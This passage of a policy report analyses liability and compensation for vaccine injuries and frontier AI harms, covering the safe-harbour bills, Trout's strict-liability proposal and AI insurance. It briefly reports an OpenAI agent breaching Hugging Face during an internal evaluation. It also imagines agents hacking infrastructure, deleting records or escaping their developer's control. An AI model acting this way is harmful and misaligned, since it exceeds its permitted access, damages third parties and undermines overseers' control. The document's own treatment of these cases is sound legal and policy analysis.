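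HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives these totals for Covid-19 claims on 1 June 2026:

| Stage | Claims |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Decided | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid | 60 |

About one claim in 240 had therefore led to a payment. KFF found that about three-quarters of the programme's payments for all countermeasures were under $10,000, although one person who developed a clotting disorder after a Covid-19 vaccination received $5.9 million.

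GAO found in 2024 that claims that went through the full medical review took an average of 24 months. The programme hired more staff and has since decided about 4,500 claims, but at that pace clearing the rest would take almost three more years.

Most of the people the programme refused never got a decision on what had caused their injuries. Of the 7,298 denied claims, 2,633 were filed too late and 2,944 lacked medical records. Reconsideration rarely helps, because claimants cannot submit new documents. By July 2024, review panels had upheld 389 of the 392 decisions they examined.

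Claimants have had little success in court either. In 2025 a judge dismissed a lawsuit that sought to move Covid-19 vaccines into the more generous vaccine programme, because Congress would first have to tax them (Bloomberg Law's *HHS Beats Suit to Cover Covid Shot Injuries in Vaccine Program* (2025)). Another claimant, Erica Samp, sued in May 2026 to make the health department write a table of injuries presumed to be caused by Covid-19 vaccines. The department then planned to propose one in November 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. The table may help people who could not prove causation, but it will not help those who applied too late.

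### What makes a fund credible

A causation rule that claimants can meet seems to matter most. Only 7% of Covid-19 claims that reached a medical decision were found eligible, whereas about 85% of recent decisions in the vaccine programme led to compensation. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the rules, because lawyers in the vaccine programme screen out hopeless claims for which they risk going unpaid, and many people probably blamed Covid-19 vaccines for unrelated illnesses. But a demanding standard requires research that doesn't yet exist for a new product. HRSA officials told GAO that the lack of evidence slowed their decisions.

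A table solves this problem only if it stays accurate. The Health Secretary can change the Vaccine Injury Table, but an advisory commission gets at least 90 days to review a proposal and the public gets 180 days to comment. Secretary Kennedy has argued for covering autism. At the average award for 2025, the whole trust fund would pay about 34,000 claims, far fewer than the number of autistic children in the United States. The PREP Act requires neither commission review nor public comment for emergency countermeasures, and a lawyer quoted by Fierce Pharma worries that no court could review an unscientific table. A drafter could instead let an independent scientific panel write the table.

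The person deciding claims should also be independent. In the countermeasures programme, the department that grants companies immunity also decides whether their products injured a claimant, and no court can review its decisions. The vaccine programme's special masters work for a court, so they can rule against the government when it disputes a claim. They have also resisted pressure from claimants, as the autism cases showed.

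A compensation fund needs secured money, but money alone does not speed up decisions. The vaccine programme has $4.66 billion in its trust fund, yet it has a backlog of over 3,400 petitions because Congress limits the number of special masters. A drafter should let the fund hire more decision-makers when claims rise and pay them from the same tax. Relying on the tax also delays cover, because a new vaccine is not covered until Congress votes to tax it. KFF describes a proposal for a pandemic fund that Congress would finance in advance and that would start automatically in an emergency.

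The claimant's deadline should run from when the injury became apparent, because people cannot claim for an illness they don't yet know they have. The fund should also have a deadline for deciding claims, with a consequence for missing it. Letting claimants go to court after 240 days was a good idea in 1986, but since *Bruesewitz* it has put little pressure on the government. An interim payment to anyone still waiting would be more useful.

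### Whether immunity makes vaccines less safe

Critics of the 1986 Act argue that makers no longer have a financial reason to improve their designs. Kennedy made this argument in 2024 when he endorsed a bill to end the protection, as Malone recounts in *Kennedy Can End Big Pharma's COVID Immunity With a Signature*. Justice Sotomayor had made a more careful version in her *Bruesewitz* dissent, warning that the ruling left nobody to ensure that makers updated their designs as science advanced.

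The tax on each dose does not restore the incentive to design safer vaccines. Suppose a company sells 50 million doses a year and injures 100 people, at a cost of $500,000 each. A new design would cost $10 million a year and halve the injuries, preventing $25 million of harm and leaving society $15 million better off. But at 75 cents a dose, the company pays $37.5 million in tax whichever design it sells, so switching would cost it $10 million. Before Congress adopted the flat rate in 1997, it taxed some vaccines more than others, at $4.56 a dose for DTP and 29 cents for polio (these rates need checking). Those rates still depended on the type of vaccine, not on each maker's record. A fund that charged companies for the injuries their own products caused would preserve much more of the incentive.

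Defenders reply that regulators and safety monitoring check vaccine safety in place of lawsuits. The FDA must approve each vaccine and can withdraw it, and the 1986 Act tells the Health Secretary to promote the development of safer ones. The vaccine scientist Peter Hotez notes in KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries* that American monitoring detected heart inflammation in about 1 in 20,000 young men after some Covid-19 vaccines. It also detected blood clots in about 1 in 500,000 recipients of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. A lawsuit over one patient's injury would be very unlikely to reveal risks that small.

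Monitoring is better at catching a dangerous vaccine than at pushing a company to improve an acceptable one. Japan switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in 1981, but the United States did not approve one for infants until 1996 (these dates need checking). American makers were immune from lawsuits for about half of that time and exposed to them for the other half, so neither immunity nor liability produced a quick change. The newer vaccine also turned out to give shorter-lasting protection. A regulator can weigh shorter protection against fewer side effects across millions of children, but a jury looking at one injured child would find it hard to do so.

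The defence is weaker for emergency countermeasures. The FDA can authorise them on less evidence than it normally requires, so more of the testing happens after people start using them. If a company then hides a problem, its victims generally can't sue until the government discovers the problem and takes action.

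## Safe harbour bills for AI developers, 2025 to 2026

Congress gave vaccine makers immunity in 1986 only after some of them had stopped selling vaccines. AI companies, by contrast, keep releasing new models even though injured people can sue them. Legislators have nevertheless proposed several safe harbours for AI developers since 2025, but none has become law. California's SB 813 passed only after legislators had removed its protection from lawsuits for developers.

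### Suing an AI developer without a safe harbour

The best-known American lawsuits against AI companies concern chatbots and teenagers who killed themselves. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida claimed that the design of a chatbot app had contributed to her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, brought similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025. The Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) noted that December that no court had yet decided whether a developer was liable in the chatbot cases. (The details of these cases, and any later rulings, need checking.)

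The *Garcia* ruling suggests that claimants can sometimes avoid the rule that software is a service, but it concerned a consumer app and someone who used it. A hospital whose records an AI agent deletes may have bought nothing from the developer, and would probably have to prove negligence. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, at least prevents developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

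European victims will have an easier claim. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. It is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 (the date, and each country's progress in adopting the rules, need checking). The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

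The directive would help much less after a catastrophe. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and the loss of non-professional data. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not claim. In most countries a manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may be valuable to a developer that does not fully understand its own model. An American safe harbour, federal or state, would not change a developer's liability under the directive for products it sells in Europe.

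### What the proposals offer developers

Four American proposals would shield developers themselves. (The RISE Act's terms need checking against the bill.)

| | What the developer must do | What it gets | What forfeits it | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, 2025 | Publish documents on the system's design and limits, and keep them up to date | Immunity for errors when a licensed professional uses the system | Recklessness, wilful misconduct or out-of-date documents | Nobody until someone sues | Introduced in June 2025, not passed |
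| Ball's plan, 2025 | Opt in, meet a private body's standards and undergo a yearly audit | Immunity from tort claims over other people's misuse | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence or non-compliance | A private body with a government licence | Proposal only |
| SB 813, early versions | Get a private body to certify its model | An affirmative defence or a presumption of reasonable care | Losing the certificate | A private body that the Attorney General has designated | Law since September 2026, without the protection |
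| SB 3444, 2026 | Publish a safety protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release | Immunity for very large harms | Intent or recklessness | Nobody | In committee |

The RISE Act would probably reduce victims' chances of compensation the least, because they could still sue the doctor or lawyer who used the system, who is usually insured. But if a doctor reasonably relies on a system that misreads a scan, the patient may have nobody to sue, because the doctor was not careless and the developer is immune. The published documents might prevent some errors by showing doctors when not to trust the system, but they would also help the developer argue that it had warned the doctor.

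Ball's plan is stricter, because an outside body examines the developer every year. The government can withdraw a body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's breaches. However, developers would choose which licensed body to use, and some would presumably choose the least strict, so they would only have to meet that body's standards to be protected.

### How SB 813 lost its protection

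California came closest to enacting a plan like Ball's, but legislators gradually dismantled it, as the official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In an early version, the state's Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models, for three years at a time. Each body needed a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, "malign persuasion" and models that act autonomously. If a model was certified when it injured someone, courts would presume the developer had taken reasonable care.

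Legislators then removed both the certificates and the presumption. They proposed a new state commission to oversee independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems, but later gave the job to the existing Government Operations Agency. Under the final law, the agency has until January 2028 to take the first steps towards selecting and regulating IVOs. It must also convene working groups on standards and report to the legislature. The official summary of the final law does not mention any protection in court or any duty on developers to hire an IVO.

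An IVO's assessment could still affect a lawsuit. A developer could offer a good report as evidence of reasonable care, just as companies in most states can already offer evidence that they complied with a safety regulation. A claimant could use a bad report to show that the developer knew of a danger. In either case, though, a jury would decide how much weight the report deserved.

Without the presumption, developers have less reason to hire an IVO. Insurers or large customers may demand an assessment, but it is unclear how many will. California has avoided giving developers legal protection for audits of unproven quality, but the market it is setting up may have few buyers.

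### Illinois SB 3444: immunity for the largest harms

SB 3444 would protect developers only when a disaster is very large. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, to give the bill its formal title, applies to "critical harm". This means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways:

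- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

A frontier model is one whose developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, or spent more than $100 million on the computing.

Suppose a developer was careless but not reckless, and had met the bill's other conditions.

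| Event | Can victims sue the developer for negligence? |
|---|---|
| A model acting alone hacks factories and does $900 million of damage | Yes |
| A model acting alone hacks factories and does $1.1 billion of damage | No |
| A criminal directs a model throughout an attack that does $2 billion of damage | Probably |
| A terrorist uses a model's help to make a biological weapon that kills 150 people | No |

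As the first two rows show, the developer's liability under SB 3444 falls to nothing when the damage reaches $1 billion. The developer would owe $900 million in the first case, as it would under a $1 billion liability cap, but nothing in the second, where it would owe $1 billion under the cap. Victims' lawyers would therefore have a reason to argue that a large attack did less damage than the developer claimed.

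The bill also does not require the harm to come from a single event. If the same model seriously injured 100 people in separate incidents and they brought claims, the developer might argue that their injuries together were one critical harm.

Except in cases involving weapons, SB 3444 reverses Ball's plan by protecting developers when a model acts on its own but not when other people misuse it. This is hard to justify because a developer has more control over how its model behaves unprompted than over what a determined criminal does with it.

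To qualify, the developer must publish a safety and security protocol before release and a transparency report at release. The protocol must include a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. The developer must also explain in the protocol whether it will use outside assessors, but it is not required to use them. The bill sets no minimum level of safety, and no official reviews the protocol. A developer that promises little can therefore qualify more easily than one that promises a lot and falls short.

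The developer must follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. A developer that promised to monitor for attempts to make weapons could close its monitoring team a month after release to save money, and it would keep its immunity unless a court found that it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This is a serious flaw, since a developer may learn most about a model's dangers after the public starts using it.

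The bill is also poorly suited to accidents that happen before a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. If a similar accident did over $1 billion of damage, the developer would not yet have published a transparency report, because the report is due only at release. A court would have to decide whether the developer was unprotected without the report, or protected because it had met every requirement that applied so far.

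Several other provisions reduce what a developer has to do.

The developer can redact trade secrets, proprietary information and anything that might compromise the model's security. It does not have to explain the redactions or give anyone an unredacted copy, so the public might be unable to tell whether the tests were adequate.

A developer need not publish anything for a model if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between that model and one it has already evaluated. Requiring the comparison to be with an evaluated model stops a developer from moving far from the original through a series of small exempt steps. However, the developer makes this judgment itself and does so privately.

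**Deemed compliance.** A developer with a broadly similar protocol also qualifies if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice, or signs an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The protection does not depend on the developer following the European rules after agreeing to them. A false statement about a federal agreement would violate the Act, but the bill sets no penalty for it.

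**Other states' laws.** A developer that complies with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counts as complying with the Illinois Act. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, without giving them immunity for it. Illinois would thus give immunity in exchange for documents that the largest developers already have to publish.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill focused on the most serious risks and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic objected that a transparency law should hold developers accountable, not free them from liability. Both positions date from spring 2026 and need checking against the companies' statements. The patchwork argument supports letting developers meet Illinois's requirements by following federal or European rules, but it doesn't support the immunity,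 since a state can recognise those rules and still let its residents sue.

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026, and it missed a series of committee deadlines (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, the last action recorded by mid-June (any later action needs checking). It will lapse in January 2027 unless the legislature revives it. Another Illinois bill, SB 315, reportedly requires outside audits of large developers without giving them immunity (its terms and status need checking). Even if SB 3444 passed, it would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, so a federal law such as the FRONTIER Act might end the immunity.

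### The FRONTIER Act: immunity for the verifier

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would protect the auditor instead of the developer. Section 5 would require developers to hire an auditor, called an independent verification organization (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department if in the previous three years they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

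The IVO would get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the developer and the department at least every six months. The developer would then have fourteen days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to give its opinion on whether the proposed fixes are enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model by emergency order.

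Section 5(q) makes the IVO immune from all claims under federal or state law for losses that result from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, with the definition of misconduct and the demanding standard of proof taken from the PREP Act. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the department's guidelines cannot be found to have committed such misconduct. The victim also cannot demand documents from the IVO until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

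These conditions make a successful lawsuit very unlikely. A bank that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied about the model, because the exception does not cover financial loss. Section 5 prohibits an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings, but it sets fines only for developers, of up to $1 million a day. The main sanction for an IVO is losing its licence, which the department must revoke if the IVO breaks its obligations, or if a model it verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

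Some protection makes sense because an IVO might earn a few million dollars from an assessment and face claims for billions, much like the maker of a valve for a nuclear plant. Few organisations would take the work on those terms, and insurers might not cover them. Liability might not make IVOs much more careful anyway. Suppose an extra test costs $5 million and reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand, which makes it worth $10 million to society. An IVO that could lose at most $500 million would reduce its own expected losses by only $500,000 if it ran the test. The department's minimum requirements for assessments would therefore probably matter more than the threat of lawsuits.

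That argument doesn't justify protecting an IVO that knowingly hides a danger. The developer chooses the IVO and may pay it, which gives the IVO a motive to be lenient. To limit this, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and requires a yearly report on the market by Congress's audit office. A better exception would cover any deliberate misrepresentation, including one that causes only financial loss, because an IVO can avoid that liability simply by telling the truth.

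### What the FRONTIER Act does to claims against developers

The FRONTIER Act gives developers no matching immunity. Section 9 pre-empts state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing and reporting incidents. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. These include negligence and product liability law, so people could still sue a developer after a catastrophe.

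A developer might argue that a verdict against it for failing to disclose test results imposes a new disclosure obligation, because the Supreme Court treated a jury's verdict as a state requirement in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. The exception for generally applicable laws should defeat this argument, but a drafter could remove any doubt by adding a sentence that expressly preserves tort claims.

It is less clear whether section 9 would pre-empt a state law imposing strict liability on frontier developers. It probably would not, because a duty to pay for harm is not a duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report an incident. If it did, the exception would not apply, because the law would target AI developers.

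Keeping developers liable also gives them a reason to follow the IVO's recommendations. Section 5 imposes fines for failing to respond to those recommendations, but not for rejecting them. Without an emergency order, a developer could respond on time, refuse to make the changes and carry on. But if someone were then injured, a report warning of that danger would be strong evidence of carelessness. Developers must publish a redacted version of each report within thirty days, so claimants would know what to ask for, and must keep the full version for at least five years.

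It is also good that passing an assessment is not a defence in court. The bill treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $40 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve those losses. The model meets the bill's test without the safeguard, because its expected benefits already exceed its expected losses. But a reasonable developer would spend $1 billion to prevent $20 billion of expected harm. A court applying ordinary negligence law could hold the developer liable for leaving the safeguard out, but not if it had to treat the assessment as conclusive.

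On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a new version of the bill that would pre-empt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The present bill lapses when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so someone would have to reintroduce it. A drafter should check whether the new text keeps the immunity for IVOs.

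Anthropic has circulated a rival federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Neither account mentions immunity for developers. Its absence would fit Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444, but needs to be checked against the draft itself.

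### Bills that would make developers pay more

Other legislators want to make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems, which would settle whether software is a product. The Drug & Device Law Blog lists four grounds for suing under the bill: negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect.

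In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, one of two proposals that month responding to AI agents that hack other people's computers. The bill would make developers liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable safeguards against it. The liability would be criminal as well as civil, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Liability still depends on fault, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable.

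Trahan released the other proposal, a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That would help the hospital whose records were deleted, because under present law it has a harder case than a customer of the developer. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists both proposals among those the new Congress may take up, but warns that a divided government makes their prospects uncertain.

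The two proposals from Trahan's office work well together. The FRONTIER Act would remove the verifier as a defendant and the CLAIM Act would make the developer easier to sue, so victims would have one obvious party to sue, as under the nuclear conventions. Unlike the conventions, the FRONTIER Act does not require that party to hold insurance, and a drafter should check whether the CLAIM Act does.

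The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, has made the most far-reaching proposal. Its model bill for states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act; Tsalidis, 2026), treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity. American courts have long applied strict liability to such activities, for example blasting with explosives. The bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their frontier models cause.

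The bill also tries to stop developers from passing the cost to others. According to a Future of Life Institute summary (2026), it would void any contract that makes someone else indemnify a frontier developer, and bar developers from using liability waivers or compulsory arbitration. Victims would have six years from discovering their injury to sue, which avoids the harsh deadline that defeated thousands of Covid-19 vaccine claims. They could still bring negligence and product liability claims.

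The ARCH Act and SB 3444 treat much the same disasters in opposite ways. If a model acting alone killed 150 people, the developer would be strictly liable under the ARCH Act but could be immune under SB 3444, even if it had been careless. The ARCH Act is much better for victims, but only if the developer can pay. The institute argues that strict liability gives developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. That incentive would be too weak for a developer that couldn't pay the damages, so the bill would work better with compulsory insurance.

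### Whether any bill asks for more liability in return

All four proposals would shield developers in return for compliance, and none would require them to accept new liability. A developer would not have to pay damages without proof of fault, give up a defence, buy insurance or contribute to a compensation fund.

The AI LEAD Act, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the ARCH Act would each expose developers to more claims without offering anything in exchange, such as a liability cap or immunity. The FRONTIER Act would add duties and fines for developers, but the immunity it provides would go to another party.

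The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn published in March 2026, comes closest to a trade in which developers accept more liability in return for less regulation. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would impose a duty of care and liability on developers while pre-empting some state AI rules. The relief may be small, because states could still pass laws that protect people more than the federal one, and many general consumer protection laws might survive. The draft is not a liability safe harbour, because it would not shield developers from damages.

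Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that the AI LEAD Act would let a business that uses a developer's AI system ask a court to drop the business from a case if the developer is solvent and available to be sued. For example, a shop that installed a faulty chatbot could leave the developer to face the claim, unless the shop had modified or misused the chatbot or the developer had gone bankrupt. Congress could add a similar solvency condition to the FRONTIER Act, so that an IVO kept its immunity only while the developer it assessed had enough insurance or assets to pay the victims.

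## Would the nuclear model suit frontier AI?

Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers liable without fault in return for a cap on their liability, a trade that none of the safe harbour bills offers. His later work casts doubt on part of the proposal.

### Trout's proposal

Trout would make frontier developers liable to outsiders for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might identify them by the amount of damage, the technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what the event harmed (such as a power grid).

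The definition includes near misses, which are probably much more common than catastrophes. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a power grid's controls, and an engineer disconnects it after it has done $2 million of damage. Under negligence law, the grid company would have to prove that the developer was careless. Under Trout's scheme, the developer would owe the $2 million anyway, because the agent could easily have blacked out a region. The developer's insurer could also learn from the claim. But Trout does not settle who would decide what "easily could have" happened. The NRC can measure radiation and count injuries, but there is no comparable measure of how close an agent came to causing a blackout.

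Trout wants strict liability because he thinks developers can prevent these harms most cheaply, and because they expose the public to far more risk than the public exposes them to. Strict liability is also more predictable than negligence and leaves less to argue about in court.

Making the developer the only liable party would reduce litigation and, as with reactors, let insurers commit all their capacity to one policy.

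The cap is mainly meant to keep premiums affordable. Trout thinks this is justified because frontier AI may also benefit people who never pay for it. He suspects that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

He gives four reasons for compulsory insurance:

- Developers may be unable to pay for a catastrophe themselves.
- The developer that moves fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, and a premium would charge it for a risk it would otherwise ignore.
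- If insurance were optional, the riskiest developers would be the keenest to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone.
- Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

Trout does not expect insurance to replace regulation, and he would leave risks too large for any insurer to the government.

### Whether the developer is best placed to prevent the harm

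Trout relies on economic studies which find that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than users. Users have less influence when a system is more autonomous, or when the developer knows much more about it than they do.

Deliberate misuse is the hardest case for this premise. A terrorist may split a plan into innocent-looking questions, and the developer may never see the whole of it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI developers should answer for misuse, as nuclear operators are responsible for harm that other people cause if the operator's security was inadequate. But that principle depends on a security failure, whereas under Trout's proposal the developer would pay even if its safeguards were excellent.

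The reply is that the threat of a lawsuit will not deter a terrorist, whereas a developer can test a model for dangerous knowledge, refuse requests and close accounts. This argument is persuasive for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but much weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, because the developer's last real chance to prevent misuse comes before release. Strict liability would mostly discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. A legislature might want that for the most dangerous ones, but it should make that choice openly.

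Exclusive liability would also shield careless customers. A power company might give an AI agent far more access than the agent needs, yet owe outsiders nothing after a critical occurrence. A nuclear operator can shut down its own plant, but an AI developer does not run its customers' systems and may not know how they are set up. A drafter could still bar victims from suing the customer, but give the developer a right of recourse against a grossly careless customer.

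The nuclear conventions excuse an operator when war causes the accident. An AI statute would need to specify whether a hostile state's cyberattack counts as war, since such an attack is one of the more likely ways a model could cause billions of dollars of damage.

### Whether anyone can trace the harm to one model

Even under strict liability, victims have to prove causation. In a blog post on what AI can learn from nuclear insurance, aashishreddy points out that the path from a reactor failure to the harm is fairly clear, whereas a model's contribution to a biological attack might pass through several intermediate steps.

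Suppose an attacker uses one company's model to choose a pathogen, another's to plan the laboratory work and a third's to get past a supplier's checks. If the attacker could have found each answer elsewhere, perhaps none of the developers caused the attack under the usual but-for test. A rule that channels liability to a single developer would also need a way to identify which one.

Developers' records sometimes make the problem easier. OpenAI, for example, traced the Hugging Face breach to an agent built on its own models. The blog post suggests transparency rules that would let investigators reconstruct what happened, and statutory presumptions about causation. For instance, a court could presume that a model contributed to an attack if the logs show that it helped substantially. If several models helped, the victims could claim the full amount from any of the developers, which would then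 split the cost among themselves.

This would not help when the attacker ran a downloaded model and left no logs, or when the harm came from thousands of different companies' agents interacting. Trout accepts in a later article that developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms of the second kind. The premise is therefore soundest for an agent that escapes its developer's control and does the damage itself.

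### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most insurance for AI accidents is "silent cover", meaning the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers have mostly not priced this risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The paper's contributors include insurers and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, so it would benefit if more companies bought cover.

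Developers typically hold several kinds of insurance that might cover an AI accident. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay if a negligently built agent writes faulty code or gives a client wrong information. Commercial general liability insurance may pay if an agent inside a physical product injures someone. A few cyber policies may pay if an agent creates a security hole. The largest companies can also use a *captive*, an insurer that they own and that insures only them.

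The amounts of insurance that AI developers carry are mostly private. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources said the figure was much lower (this needs checking). Even $300 million is less than the $500 million of cover that every American nuclear site must carry.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in late 2025. These exclusions hardly matter for catastrophes, because existing policies almost certainly already exclude acts of war, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those policies also limit the payment for any single claim.

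Specialist firms such as Armilla and Testudo now sell insurance written for AI, as do established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that these products cover only small and medium-sized accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. Trout and colleagues think businesses that use AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers pool their incident data and agree on standards.

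For now, though, they advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model. Three suppliers account for over 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They suggest covering the worst disasters through special institutions, such as a government-backed mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. So even people trying to build an AI insurance market expect the events in Trout's original proposal to fall outside the ordinary insurance market.

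### Pricing a risk with almost no loss history

Insurers use several tests to decide whether they can cover a risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces them to a 1982 list by Baruch Berliner, which includes whether losses happen by chance, how large the biggest could be, whether the customer knows more than the insurer, and whether the premium is acceptable to both. An AI catastrophe does badly on most of these tests. A terrorist attack using AI would not happen by chance, nobody knows the maximum loss, and developers know far more about their models than any insurer does. A liability cap would limit the insurer's maximum loss but would not solve the other problems.

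Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and raising the limits as they learn from claims. This may not work for frontier AI, because claims involving last year's models may be a poor guide to the risks of newer ones. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue, based on the experience of cyber insurance, that insurers will struggle to tell which AI companies are riskier.

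Trout replies that insurers have priced some catastrophes well with few past losses to go on. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32% of their premiums. His best example is nuclear insurance. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual incidents supported the insurers' figure.

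Neither example is as strong as it looks. Cyber insurers stay profitable partly by excluding the worst attacks. The nuclear study tested how often reactor cores are damaged, but a liability insurer needs to know how much harm reaches the public, and nuclear insurers have admitted that they rely mostly on judgment to estimate that harm. They may also have been right by accident, since an insurer that charges extra for uncertainty will seem to have judged the risk well whenever the experts are overconfident.

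Terrorism insurance is a worse precedent. Before September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have noticed, even if they are unsure how likely it is, but fail badly with dangers they have not thought of. He would therefore require insurers to search for new threats.

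Insurers could also use safety tests in place of missing claims data, much as cyber insurers can learn from hired hackers. A developer whose agents resisted every attempt to trick them would pay a lower premium than one whose agents did not. This may work for known weaknesses, but a good score on today's tests is weak evidence about dangers that nobody has designed a test for.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year. Nuclear sites pay about 0.3%, so AI developers would pay twenty to thirty times as much for each dollar of cover. They could afford it, since $500 million of cover would cost at most $50 million a year. The bigger problem is the amount of cover available, because Trout expects that private insurers won't offer limits much above $500 million.

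He also accepts that premiums may depend on crude measures, such as a developer's size and the industries it sells to. Such premiums would discourage developers from expanding risky business too fast, but they would not reward a developer for being more careful than another of the same size.

### Whether a cap would weaken care

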